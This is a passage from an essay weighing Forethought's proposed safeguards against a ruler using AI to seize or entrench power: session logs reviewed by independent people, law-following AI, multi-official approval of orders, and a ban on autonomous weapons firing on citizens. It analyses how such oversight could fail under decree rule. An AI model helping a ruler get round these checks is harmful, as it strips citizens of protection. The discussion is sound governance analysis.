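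Singling out the opposition might itself be illegal, but each copy would see only one company at a time. If the government reset her every evening, she could not notice that the previous day's company had also supported the opposition. Forethought expects some misuse of AI to become apparent only over many sessions, and recommends keeping logs for people to review. A ruler's own officials would be poor reviewers, so independent people would also need access to the logs.

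People sometimes refuse orders that the authorities consider lawful. A military court convicted Xu Qinxian for refusing to lead his troops into Beijing in 1989. A commander who accepted that court's view of the law would have led them in. In a country where the ruler can make law by decree, a staff loyal to the law would differ very little from a staff loyal to him.

Several of Forethought's safeguards would also fail against a ruler like this. Requiring several officials and a court to approve major orders does little good once he has appointed all of them, and a legislature he controls could overrule a supplier's contract. One of the more tentative suggestions might work better, which is to forbid fully autonomous weapons to fire on a country's own citizens and leave any insurrection by humans to a human army. The ruler would still depend on soldiers who could refuse an order to shoot,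 even if every court had approved it. The same soldiers could stage a coup, and a country that adopted the rule would be accepting that risk in exchange for the protection. The ruler's legislature could repeal the rule, but the soldiers would know about the repeal before the machines replaced them.
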